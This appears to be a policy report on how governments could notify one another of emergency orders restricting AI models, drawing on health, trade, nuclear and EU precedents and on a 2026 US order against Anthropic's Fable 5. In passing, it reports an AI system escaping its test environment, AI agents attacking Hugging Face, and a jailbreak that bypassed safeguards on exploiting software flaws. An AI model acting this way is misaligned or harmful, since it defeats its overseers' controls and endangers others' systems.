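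The 38 does not give a compliance rate, because nobody knows how many states owed a notice on that date. By mid-February nearly all the parties in the Asia-Pacific had restricted travel from high-risk regions, and about a month later nearly every country had done so. *How Did Human Rights Fare in Amendments to the International Health Regulations?* describes many governments imposing restrictions reflexively, sometimes for domestic political reasons, and without giving a public health justification.

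When a disease is new, it can be hard to judge whether a measure was scientifically sound, so *Managing borders during public health emergencies of international concern* proposes judging compliance partly by procedure. A government would show that it had applied a recognised decision method, weighed the relevant values openly and repeated the process as events unfolded. This approach may suit AI, because experts disagree more about when a model is dangerous than about how most diseases spread. But a government could follow every step and still reach the conclusion it wanted.

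### The United States and the health regulations

The United States, which issued the June directive, has been distancing itself from this system. In January 2025 President Trump notified the United Nations that the country would leave the WHO, and it was scheduled to leave in January 2026 (Ahmad 2025, *US to Officially Withdraw from WHO in 2026 After Trump’s Decision*). On 17 July 2025, two days before the deadline, the US government also rejected the 2024 amendments to the Regulations in a letter that gave no reasons. China accepted the amendments. Ten other states rejected them, though most of the eleven said they needed parliamentary approval first.

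The United States was still bound by the older rules after rejecting the amendments, and those rules already contained the 24-hour and 48-hour deadlines. The effect of leaving the WHO is less certain. A state can be a party to the rules without being a WHO member, as Liechtenstein and the Holy See are, but a government that has left the organisation may not consider itself bound.

The United States does not appear to have softened its attitude. In October 2026 it was one of three countries to vote against a UN declaration on pandemic prevention, preparedness and response, according to Raw Story's *‘They are going to kill us’* (2026). The American objections concern health policy and sovereignty, so they do not prove that the United States would reject a duty to report AI measures. But a proposal openly modelled on the WHO's rules would start at a disadvantage there.

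### Urgent product rules at the World Trade Organization

Trade law has a similar procedure for product rules. Under the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, a WTO member must normally publish a draft rule and let other members comment if the rule would significantly affect trade and either departs from international standards or has none to follow. Article 2.10 lets the member skip these steps when an urgent problem of safety, health, environmental protection or national security arises or threatens to arise.

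The member must then notify the others through the WTO secretariat immediately after adopting the rule. The notice identifies the rule and the products, and briefly explains the aim, the reasons and the urgent problem. After the rule has taken effect, other members can still ask for the full text, comment in writing and request a discussion, and the member must take their comments into account.

The Agreement on Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures, which covers food safety and animal and plant health, has nearly the same emergency procedure in paragraph 6 of Annex B, but health protection is its only ground for urgency. Neither agreement lets the secretariat judge a notice. Other members can raise a complaint in the relevant committee or bring a formal dispute, in which a panel can find that the rule breaks the agreement. Since December 2019, a losing government has been able to stall the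 result by appealing, because the Appellate Body has too few members to hear cases.

Governments routinely use these emergency procedures, for example to block imports after an outbreak of animal disease, and many used them for medical goods in 2020. As with the health regulations, the compliance rate is unknown, because the WTO can count only the measures that governments notify or others discover.

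The technical barriers agreement accepts national security as a reason for acting urgently but still requires a notice, which would help with AI. A government may withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests, but it must at least report that the rule exists, which products it covers and roughly why it was needed.

The main difficulty is scope, because the agreement applies to products, and a chatbot that customers reach over the internet is more naturally a service. The agreement would more plausibly cover a safety rule for robots or for devices with a built-in AI model. A one-off order to a single company may not be a "technical regulation" either, since that term refers to mandatory rules on product characteristics or production methods. For services, a member must report significant changes to its laws promptly and at least once a year, but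 a yearly report would be far too slow for a shutdown.

### Nuclear accidents

The best-known duty to report a technological hazard arose from the Soviet Union's failure to promptly report the Chernobyl accident. After the explosion on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing publicly for two days, until workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. Five months after the accident, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted the *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986).

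The duty applies when an accident releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and the release may cross a border and matter for another state's radiological safety. The state must notify the countries at risk and the IAEA "forthwith", with no fixed number of hours. The first message reports only that the accident happened, its nature, its time and, where appropriate, its location. The state must then promptly send whatever it knows about the cause, the release, the weather, monitoring results and the protective measures it has taken or planned outside the site. It must keep sending updates until the emergency ends.

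Splitting the information in this way lets a government warn its neighbours before it understands what went wrong. Each party must also name a contact point that is always available to receive the first message. The state may mark its detailed information as confidential. The IAEA must pass on the initial notification, and it provides the details to any party or member state that asks.

The convention gives the IAEA no power to inspect the site or to rule that a government reported too late. States can take a dispute to arbitration or the International Court of Justice if they have not settled it within a year, but a state can opt out of this when it joins.

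A limited search found no official count of how often governments have invoked the convention, and the treaty does not require a public register of notifications. The number is probably small, because few accidents threaten other countries in this way. Japan gave the IAEA extensive information after the 2011 Fukushima accident, but this was not necessarily a formal notification.

A 2017 case shows how the threshold can work against disclosure. That autumn, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium, which scientists traced to the southern Urals. Russia denied that its Mayak nuclear complex was the source, and no government reported an accident. The concentrations over Europe were too low to threaten health there, so the state responsible could have argued that it had no duty to notify. Other governments knew about the release only because instruments can detect radioactive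 particles that drift across borders, whereas a dangerous AI model inside a company's data centre leaves no such trace.

The convention's list of covered facilities and activities also omits nuclear weapons, so states can choose whether to report accidents involving them. Governments negotiating an AI agreement would probably want the same freedom for military systems.

### The European Union's safeguard procedure

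Only the EU's AI Act already requires states to tell other countries about a restriction on AI. This duty binds the 27 member states and covers AI systems that national authorities supervise. The European Commission handles the general-purpose models behind those systems under its own powers.

Under Article 79, if a national authority finds that an AI system breaks the Act and presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall the system within 15 working days at most. If the company does not do enough, the authority must provisionally restrict or ban the system. It must then notify the Commission and the other member states "without undue delay".

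The notice must identify the system, its origin and its supply chain, and describe the alleged breach, the risk, and the nature and duration of the measure. It must also include the company's arguments, which none of the other duties requires. That requirement would have been valuable in June, when the government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was.

Other authorities and the Commission have three months to object. If none of them does, the measure counts as justified under the law, and the other member states must also take appropriate steps against the system. If one of them objects, Article 81 requires the Commission to consult the authority and the company and to decide within six months of the original notice. If the Commission finds the measure unjustified, the member state must withdraw it. The deadlines fall to 30 and 60 days for practices that the Act prohibits,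 such as social scoring.

Under the text adopted in 2024, this procedure applies from 2 August 2026, so it is too new to have a compliance record. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the requirements for high-risk systems, in most cases to December 2027. This would leave the procedure in place but give authorities fewer breaches to act on in the meantime.

An earlier Italian case gives some idea of how other authorities might respond. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority issued an urgent order against ChatGPT over its use of personal data, and OpenAI blocked users in Italy for about four weeks. The authority published its reasons, and within two weeks its European counterparts had set up a joint task force on the service. They could act quickly because they applied the same law and already met regularly, which would not be true of most governments receiving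 an AI notice.

The Commission's power to overturn a national measure is the strongest in any of these systems and the hardest to copy. Member states accept it because they share a single market, and a court can enforce the result. The United States and China have no comparable market or court between them.

| Duty | What triggers it | Deadline | Required content | Recipient | Reviewer's power | Record |
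|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICCPR, Article 4 | Measure: suspending Covenant obligations in a proclaimed emergency | Immediately | Provisions suspended and reasons | Other parties, through the UN Secretary-General | Human Rights Committee can find a violation | About one party in eight derogated over COVID-19 |
| Health Regulations, Article 6 | Hazard: a possible international health emergency | 24 hours after assessment | Source, cases, deaths, test results, measures taken | WHO | Can seek confirmation and, in some cases, inform other states | Considerable delays in 2020 and before |
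| Health Regulations, Article 43 | Measure: significant interference with international traffic | 48 hours after implementation | Measure, health rationale, scientific information | WHO, which informs other parties | Can ask the state to reconsider | 38 states had reported by 29 February 2020; number required unknown |
| WTO urgent rules | Measure: an urgent product, food or animal and plant health rule | Immediately | Rule, products, aim, reasons, urgent problem | Other members, through the secretariat | Members comment; a panel can rule in a dispute | Routine use; compliance rate unknown |
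| Nuclear convention | Hazard: an accident that may affect another state | Forthwith | Nature, time and place, then cause, release and protective measures | States at risk and the IAEA | None for the IAEA; arbitration or the International Court of Justice, with an opt-out | No official count found |
| EU AI Act, Article 79 | Measure: a national restriction on an AI system | Without undue delay | System, breach, risk, measure, duration, company's arguments | Commission and member states | Commission can require withdrawal of the measure | Too new |

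### A dangerous model or a government order

In the June case, the alleged jailbreak was the hazard and the order to Anthropic was the measure. If Washington had reported only the hazard, other governments could have checked models on their own territory for the same weakness, but they might not have known that their agencies were about to lose access. They could have prepared for that loss if Washington had reported only the measure, but they would not have learned what weakness to look for.

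A duty to report hazards would cover more of what has happened so far. Unlike a duty to report measures, it could apply when no government has ordered anything, as when OpenAI's system escaped its test environment in July or the company paused training in September. It would also apply to a government that knew about a serious danger and chose to do nothing.

But AI hazards are harder to report safely than public health hazards. Announcing a cholera outbreak does not usually help anyone spread the disease, whereas a detailed account of a jailbreak can serve as instructions for using it, and any recipient could leak it. The WHO's practice of holding back early reports would reduce this risk, though a single careless official could still disclose a vulnerability.

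Governments also have reasons not to report. Forty-three countries closed their borders to people who had been in the countries with widespread Ebola transmission. A government that reported a defect in its leading company's model could expect foreign regulators to restrict that model and competitors to advertise the fact. A government that reports a measure has less to lose, because its order is usually already visible. Millions of users, for example, noticed within hours that Fable 5 had stopped working.

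### Article 43 applied to the June directive

If the United States had owed other countries a duty worded like Article 43, but covering access to AI instead of travel and trade, the directive would easily have met the test of significant interference. The threshold is 24 hours, and the directive led to foreign users losing the models for about nineteen days. Article 43 covers refusals of departure as well as entry, so the duty would have applied even though the American government was restricting exports, not imports. This is an advantage over the commitments on trade in services.

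Anthropic received the letter on a Friday afternoon. The US government would have had until Sunday afternoon to send its reasons and the technical evidence for them. The European Commission complained about discrimination within those two days, and it could have based a request for consultations on an official explanation. American officials would also have had to explain why no less restrictive alternative, such as requiring Anthropic to block the particular technique, was reasonably available. The compulsory review after three months would have come too late to matter.

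None of this would have required the US government to identify a human right it was suspending or show a threat to the life of the nation. Under Article 43, a state reports because its measure burdens other countries, even if it is complying with every other rule. Article 43 is therefore the better model for an order that withdraws an AI system from users abroad.

It would still need two changes. Its exclusion of security measures would have let the United States avoid the duty, since the directive cited national security. Drafters could define the trigger only by a measure's effect, so that any order cutting off foreign users for more than a day required a notice, whatever the government called it. They could also adopt the WTO's approach to secrets, which lets a government withhold sensitive details but not the existence of the measure.

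The other change concerns the standard for review. The WHO can compare a border closure with its own recommendations, which come from experts who have studied the outbreak. No international body issues recommendations on when to suspend an AI model. Until one does, a reviewer could check whether a government gave reasons and considered alternatives, but would have little basis for saying the restriction went too far.

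Even with these changes, a duty based on Article 43 would not cover an order to halt a training run, since foreign users would lose nothing. Yet other governments may need to know about this kind of order most, because their own companies could be weeks away from training a model with the same dangerous ability. Only a duty to report the hazard would cover such an order, and Article 6 of the health regulations is an example of how a state can report a danger and its response together.

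## What would an AI notice have to say, and by when?

A workable rule would give a government 48 hours to report an order that cuts off foreign users, and ten days to explain it fully. The order would need an end date no more than 30 days away, and other governments would hear of every change, renewal and termination. This design draws on precedents in human rights, health, trade and nuclear law, but no treaty contains it, and negotiators could reasonably choose other numbers.

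### Which orders would require a notice

The duty should cover any binding instruction to suspend, limit or withdraw an AI system or to halt its development, whatever law the government relies on. A narrower definition could have missed the June directive, which did not formally ban anything. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the directive, which was confidential, required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the Commerce Department can use an "is informed" letter to impose a licence requirement on one company privately, and that outsiders could read this letter only after Bloomberg published it on 16 June.

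Informal requests are harder to define. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that, according to former White House AI adviser David Sacks, the administration first asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or pull the model. If Anthropic had pulled it, foreign users would have lost access without any order to report. A request should therefore require notice when the government could have issued an order instead and the company's compliance cuts off existing users. OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 would not require notice, because nobody abroad had the model yet.

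A compute threshold, such as the FRONTIER Act's 10^26 operations, would be a simple way to define which systems the duty to notify covers. But developers do not always publish how much compute they used, and a smaller model may have a dangerous capability. The duty should also apply to any general-purpose model that a government restricts because of what the model can do. This would prevent a government from claiming that a model is too dangerous for foreigners to use while also claiming that it is too minor to require a notice.

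An order affecting users would meet the test if people in at least one other country were likely to lose access for more than 24 hours. An order to halt a training run does not cut off access, so it needs a separate test based on whether the government acted because of a danger that other developers' models might also pose. A halt over a copyright dispute would not meet this second test.

### The June directive as a notice

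Most of the fields adapt the list in the Siracusa Principles, which the UN Economic and Social Council (1985) circulated as a UN document. The field on lesser measures reflects the Principles' rule that a state should not derogate where ordinary limitations are enough. The field for the conditions for lifting the order comes from MIRI's draft clause on protective action, and the field for the company's arguments comes from the EU AI Act.

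The entries below use what the public eventually learned about the June directive.

| Field | Entry from public information | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Export Control Reform Act, section 4817(b)(1), on emerging technologies; export regulations, section 744.22(b), on military-intelligence uses | Why a rule about particular countries justified a worldwide measure |
| System or activity | Access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 | Nothing |
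| Type of danger | A way around safeguards that limit help with finding and exploiting software flaws | An official description, including which model was affected |
| Measures | Licence required for access by foreign nationals, with criminal and civil penalties | Nothing |
| Area and people affected | Foreign nationals everywhere, including Anthropic's employees; in practice, every user | Number of users by country; essential services affected |
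| Why less would not do | None | The whole explanation |
| Start | 12 June 2026, 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time | Nothing |
| End date | None | A date |
| Conditions for lifting | None in the letter | The whole list |
| Company's arguments | The flaws were minor and other public models could find them | Nothing |

The easy entries are mostly the ones foreign users could discover for themselves. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter gave no reasons and applied "until further notice", according to a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

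Even the type of danger is uncertain. An unnamed official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos, but Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a bypass of Fable's safeguards. Only Fable was open to the public, so whoever filled in the notice would have had to say which product was affected.

A government would find the field on lesser measures the hardest to fill in convincingly. According to Sacks, officials had asked for a voluntary fix and Anthropic had refused. That is part of an answer, but it does not explain why officials could not have ordered the company to block the reported technique. Anthropic eventually blocked it by training a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The company says the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, although it also flags harmless coding requests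 more often. The classifier was not ready on 12 June, so some temporary restriction might still have been defensible.

Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the United States has no proportionate remedies for this kind of problem. An honest entry might therefore have been that the law offered no milder option. Foreign governments would then at least have known that the order's severity was a poor indication of how serious the flaw was.

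The conditions for lifting the order changed, or at least the public explanation did. On 12 June the official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, perhaps within weeks. According to DW's account of the final letter, Lutnick lifted the restrictions after Anthropic had made commitments that included proactively detecting and addressing security problems. A foreign agency that relied on the first explanation would have been watching the government's progress rather than Anthropic's commitments.

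Members of Congress could not fill in the blank fields either. On 18 June, four members of the House, including sponsors of both the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, sent Lutnick twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls*, 2026). They asked for the factual basis of the order, whether other models had the same capability, whether the company had been offered a chance to fix the problem, and what criteria would end the restriction. They also offered to hear the answers in a classified session. Their questions closely match the blank fields, which suggests that a legislature would also want the information the form covers.

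### The timetable

The deadline for the notice should run from when the order takes effect. Outbreak reports are timed from an official assessment, and the time of an assessment is much easier to dispute.

| Step | Deadline | Date in the June case |
|---|---|---|
| First notice | 48 hours after the order takes effect | 14 June |
| Fuller report | 10 days after the order takes effect | 22 June |
| Notice of a change | 48 hours after the change | 28 June, for the partial lifting on 26 June |
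| Renewal | At least 3 days before the order expires, for no more than 30 days | 9 July, if the order had continued |
| Termination | Same day | 30 June |
| Closing report | 30 days after termination | 30 July |

The first notice would list the legal basis, the system, the measures, the people affected, and the start and end dates, and describe the danger in one sentence. A government should know all of this when it signs the order. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) says that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, so giving the government 48 hours to describe the same order seems generous. A 24-hour limit would be possible, but it would leave little time to translate the notice and check what it might reveal. States have already accepted a 48-hour limit for reporting travel restrictions.

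In June that deadline would have expired on a Sunday afternoon. Outsiders did not yet have the letter, and on Monday Rozenshtein was still inferring its probable legal basis. Anthropic had already stated which system and people were affected and when the restrictions began, so an official notice would have added the legal basis, an end date and the government's description of the danger.

The remaining fields take more work to complete, particularly if officials have acted quickly. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls, told a House committee in July that the June order had not gone through an interagency review and that none was required, according to S&P Global (2026). A government in that position may need time to collect evidence from its own agencies. Ten days would allow for some testing and still fall within the twelve days that the European Court accepted in the Lawless case.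 A fixed deadline would also prevent a delay of months like the one in the Greek case.

A report due on day 30 would have come too late to be useful in June, because the Commerce Department lifted the order on day 18 and users regained access on day 19. A report due on day 10 could still have affected what other governments did. It would have been incomplete, because Anthropic and the government were still examining the evidence, but it could have recorded where they disagreed. On 30 June, Anthropic acknowledged that Fable had produced code demonstrating how to exploit one of the flaws, which it had not mentioned in its 12 June statement. It added that every other model it tested could do the same, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

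The 30-day limit is more arbitrary. It matches the limit on emergency changes in MIRI's draft and is shorter than the 45 days the FRONTIER Act allows for a provisional order. A two-week limit would have expired on 26 June, while engineers were still working on the fix, and the government would probably have renewed the order automatically. Under a 90-day limit, a mistaken order could outlast most of the work needed to correct it. The government should report what has changed since the last notice with each renewal, because repeated extensions otherwise tend to become routine.

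The three-day margin for renewals is based on a case from 2020, when the United Nations circulated one of Guatemala's extensions after the original period had expired. The body that receives AI notices should therefore have its own 24-hour deadline for passing them on, with translations to follow if necessary.

The partial lifting on 26 June would have tested the rule on changes. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes a letter in which Lutnick removed the licence requirement for organisations named in an annex and for their foreign employees. He could alter the list "at any time". Anthropic described the approved organisations as American, so the partial lifting did little for foreign governments unless their nationals worked for one of these organisations. A notice could have stated this in one sentence without naming them.

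The final letter would need little rewriting to serve as a termination notice. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the letter said a licence was "no longer required" for either model. The same-day rule comes from the Siracusa Principles. The termination notice should also say when service is likely to resume, because lifting an order does not itself restore service. The closing report would explain what fixed the problem and whether the restriction had caused harm abroad.

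### Could the reasons help an attacker?

The most serious objection to giving reasons is that a description of a jailbreak can also serve as instructions for using it. Attackers can learn where to look even from a vague notice. If a close competitor of the restricted model has the same weakness, the notice could put the competitor's users at risk before its developer has a fix.

The risk of disclosure was probably smaller in June. Anthropic itself described the technique on 12 June, but it was taking Fable offline for everyone in response to the government's order, so attackers could not use the description against that model. An order would not give the same protection if people had already downloaded a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), because it could not recall every copy.

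A government could divide the notice into a public part and a sealed annex. The public part would state that a danger exists, what kind it is and what defenders should do. The annex would contain the method, test results and intelligence sources.

A recent disclosure about cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data private, shows that this division is possible. In a joint statement published on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography protecting the internet while testing unreleased models. They said that the flaws lay in the underlying mathematics, posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers. They advised everyone to move to those standards and promised to move their own systems in the first half of 2027. They withheld their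 methods, the exact dates of discovery and the names of the vulnerable algorithms.

Anthropic had made the opposite choice in July. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected a system in use. The two cases suggest that a government filing a notice should publish the method if nobody can use it against a working system, and otherwise seal it until defenders have had time to act.

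Partial disclosure caused problems in December. The government issued its own warning on 2 December, three days before the companies explained what they had found. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, describe a week of conflicting warnings that unsettled markets. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, read the joint statement as strong evidence that no cryptographic catastrophe was imminent, but readers still had to take the companies' word for it. A government using a sealed annex should publish the limits of the danger, including which systems are safe, at the same time as the warning.

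The December case supports the public half of the design much better than the confidential annex. The companies told the US government first and consulted it on what to publish, but they did not have to give the method to a group of governments that might include rivals with their own hacking units.

Governments could also abuse the annex by putting every reason in it and leaving the public notice as empty as Uruguay's. To limit this, the rules should require a public summary of each sealed item and forbid governments from sealing the identity of the system, the measures, the people affected or the dates. Each claim of secrecy should expire after 90 days unless the government renews it with reasons. Ninety days would have been more than enough in June, because Anthropic published an account of the flaw and its fix on day 18.

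A public severity score would make the summary more informative. Anthropic and several partners are drafting one for jailbreaks. It would measure how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it permits, how much effort an attacker needs, and how easily someone could find it. On Anthropic's account, the June jailbreak would score low on the first two. Sacks described it as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon", which implies a much higher score. Publishing both sides' scores would have shown other governments what was in dispute without giving them the prompts. But the drafters have a commercial interest in low scores, so a reviewer should not rely on the company's assessment alone.

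For the most sensitive material, a government could keep the file and submit only a digital fingerprint of it, a short string of characters computed from the contents. Any later change to the file would produce a different fingerprint, so reviewers could inspect the evidence months later and know that the government had not rewritten it. The fingerprint would not prove that the contents were true. The parties would also need to choose a fingerprinting method that the December discoveries had not weakened.

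### What incident-reporting laws keep confidential

Several laws already require AI developers to report sensitive information about dangerous incidents to officials. These laws protect that information mainly by keeping the whole report from the public.

California's law is a useful domestic precedent for a short first notice. In the text reproduced by Counsel Stack, a developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The standard report includes the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The developer may amend the report later.

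The reports are exempt from California's public records law. Officials may send them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, but must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, public safety and security. Only staff with a specific need to know may see reports on the internal use of models. Even legislators may receive versions with trade secrets removed, according to CalMatters (2025). From 2027 the office must produce an annual report of anonymised, combined information.

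New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. It also exempts incident reports from public disclosure, but gives officials more discretion over whether to weigh the security risks before passing them on, as IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* explains. Anonymised annual reports under the Act begin in 2028. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that states exchange the confidential reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. A similar channel could carry sealed annexes, though most governments would trust each other less than American states do.

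The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Article 78 requires officials to protect trade secrets, source code and security interests. It also allows the Commission and member states to share confidential information with regulators outside the EU if an agreement with those regulators guarantees adequate confidentiality.

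An AI notice could borrow California's need-to-know rule and the EU's condition for sharing information abroad. The general secrecy of the American reports would not suit it, because an anonymous annual summary would not help a government whose hospitals or cyber defenders had just lost access to a model. Governments would also have to sign the confidentiality agreement before the emergency, since they could not negotiate one in 48 hours.

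## Who could receive and review the notices?

The UN Secretary-General could receive public AI notices and pass them to other governments, as his staff already do for more than 500 treaties. No existing body is ready to review the notices. Those that understand frontier AI have no authority over governments, and the Security Council, which does, has little technical knowledge. A small group of experts, vetted in advance and appointed separately for each notice, looks more practical than a new agency, at least at first.

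### Receiving, judging and responding

Under Article 4 of the ICCPR, the Secretary-General circulates notices, the Human Rights Committee later judges the measures, and the other parties can ask questions or object. Article 41 also lets a party file a complaint against another if both have accepted that procedure, but governments have hardly ever used it.

Having an official receive the notices and independent experts review them has advantages. A government is more likely to file with an official who can't rule against it. The experts also have less commercial reason than a rival government to condemn an order.

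The response to a notice would matter more with AI and would have to come sooner. Governments rarely need to do anything when they hear of a curfew in Guatemala, but if they hear of a dangerous flaw in a model, they may have to warn their banks and find a substitute for a service their hospitals use.

Many governments could not act on a notice. The UN technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, cites figures in Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) showing that high-income countries have 500 teams for responding to computer security incidents and low-income countries have six. A notice sent only to a foreign ministry would be of little use if nobody in the country could act on it. Each government should therefore name a technical contact, and those without a response team would need another country's help.

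### What a depositary may do

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) requires a treaty's depositary to act impartially, receive notifications, check that they are in "due and proper form", and inform the other parties. If a notice has a formal defect, the depositary may raise it with the state that sent it. If they disagree, the depositary refers the question to the other parties rather than settling it.

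Checking only the form of AI notices would still help. The Secretary-General's staff could ask a government to supply a missing end date, or a public summary of an item it had sealed, but they could not rule on whether it had exaggerated the danger. In 1952, after a dispute over reservations (the conditions that states attach when they join a treaty), the General Assembly similarly told the Secretary-General to circulate reservations without ruling on their legal effect.

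Under the Vienna Convention, a state has given notice once the depositary receives it, but other states have received it only once the depositary informs them, unless a treaty provides otherwise. Guatemala's 2020 curfew notice could therefore be on time and still reach other governments late.

The Secretary-General also has a political power separate from his role as depositary. Article 99 of the UN Charter lets him bring to the Security Council any matter he believes may threaten international peace and security. António Guterres invoked the article in December 2023 over the war in Gaza. A notice about an AI system attacking several countries' power grids might justify the same step. But governments might write less in their notices if they expected the Secretary-General to bring those notices to the Council.

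No treaty on AI restrictions exists, so there is no treaty depositary to receive the notices. The General Assembly could still invite voluntary notices by resolution, much as it did in 1991 when it asked governments to report major arms transfers each year to a register that the Secretary-General maintains.

The UN Secretariat would be a poor place to keep sealed annexes. It has few staff who could assess a jailbreak, and its security record is mixed. In 2019 hackers broke into dozens of servers at UN offices in Geneva and Vienna, and the organisation did not disclose the breach until journalists reported it the following January.

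### How the candidates compare

| Candidate | Relevant mandate | AI expertise | Membership | Speed | Ability to keep secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Secretary-General | Receives and circulates treaty notices | Little | Serves 193 states | Days | Weak |
| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | Assesses existing research | High | 40 individuals | Months | No known procedure for state secrets |
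| Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Discussion and exchange of lessons | Mixed | Open to all UN members, with other participants | Yearly | Unsuitable |
| Security Council | Threats to international peace | Little | 15 states, five with vetoes | Hours, if members agree | Closed meetings, but rivals attend |
| Network of government AI institutes | Joint research and testing | High | Nine countries and the EU at its launch, without China | Days | Good in some institutes, no common rules |
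| New agency | Whatever its members agree | Potentially high | Whoever joins | Years to create | Potentially strong |

#### The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue

General Assembly resolution 79/325 created both bodies in August 2025. The Panel's 40 members serve as individuals. In the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026), Guterres called the Panel the first "fully independent scientific body" of its kind with a global reach. Under the resolution, it analyses existing research and writes an annual policy-relevant but "non-prescriptive" report. It does not cover military AI.

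Reviewing an emergency order would stretch this mandate. Much of the evidence would be unpublished, and if the Panel found that the order went too far, it would come close to telling the government what to do. The Panel has shown that it can publish more than once a year. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the Panel published an account of how OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. About two months is fast for a scientific body, but the June order lasted only 18 days.

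The Panel could be more useful between emergencies, by helping to address the lack of an agreed standard for suspending a model. It could explain how much weight to give different kinds of evidence, such as a successful jailbreak or an escape during testing, without telling governments what to do.

Some developers might not accept the Panel as a judge of individual cases. Its co-chair Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, told the Security Council in September that AI companies admit to catastrophic risks "yet offer no convincing technical solutions" (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). He may well be right, but a company contesting an order could fairly ask for a different reviewer. The United States also voted against the Panel's appointment in February 2026.

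The Global Dialogue is a platform for governments and others to discuss cooperation and share lessons, according to the mandate summary in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. The Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026, after the United States had lifted the June order. A yearly public meeting can't review an emergency, but participants could examine a year's notices together and ask whether one country's orders always seemed to fall on foreign companies. The Dialogue's reach would help, since 111 of the countries at the first meeting had never joined a discussion on AI before, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

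#### The government AI institutes

Many of the best-qualified reviewers work for governments. In November 2024 nine countries and the European Union launched a network of public institutes that study and test advanced AI. The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its mission statement describes a forum for technical experts and gives it no power over its members.

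Some of the institutes already handle companies' secrets. Staff at Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, already knew Fable 5's safeguards, so they could probably have assessed the Amazon report within days. But the American institute is part of the Commerce Department, so it would have been reviewing its own department's order.

China was not a founding member of the network and would have little reason to trust its findings or send it a sealed annex. The network is better suited to helping governments respond. Its members could test whether other models had the same flaw and advise countries that lack an AI safety institute.

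#### The Security Council

The Security Council can meet within hours and issue binding orders if it finds a threat to the peace. Article 51 of the UN Charter already requires states that use force in self-defence to report their measures to the Council immediately. The Council rarely rules on these reports, but in Nicaragua's case against the United States, the International Court of Justice held in 1986 that a missing report could suggest that the state itself did not believe it was acting in self-defence. An AI agreement could borrow this rule, so that failing to notify would weaken a government's later claim that it had acted in an emergency.

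The Security Council has serious weaknesses as a reviewer. The Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* reports that it has no structured access to technical expertise on AI. It is also unclear when an AI risk would amount to a threat to the peace under Article 39 of the Charter, and the permanent members do not agree enough to create a dedicated body. However, an informal group of experts on how technology affects peace and security held its first meeting on 18 November, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026), and it could brief Council members on a notice.

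Vetoes are a harder problem, because most orders against frontier developers would come from the United States or China, and both can veto Security Council decisions. The Council might organise a joint response when neither government objects, but it could not credibly judge their orders.

#### A new agency or a list of experts

A new agency could combine expertise, authority and secure facilities, and some draft AI agreements propose one. The International Atomic Energy Agency is the usual model. Its statute forbids staff to reveal industrial secrets they learn through their work. But the agency took more than three and a half years to create, from President Dwight Eisenhower's proposal in December 1953 to the statute's entry into force in July 1957.

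The UN already has a faster alternative for chemical and biological weapons. Since 1987 the Secretary-General has been able to investigate alleged attacks at a member state's request, using experts and laboratories that governments nominate in advance. His team was in Damascus in August 2013 when a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in the suburbs. On 16 September, 26 days after the attack, the team confirmed that sarin had been used, but its mandate did not allow it to name the attacker.

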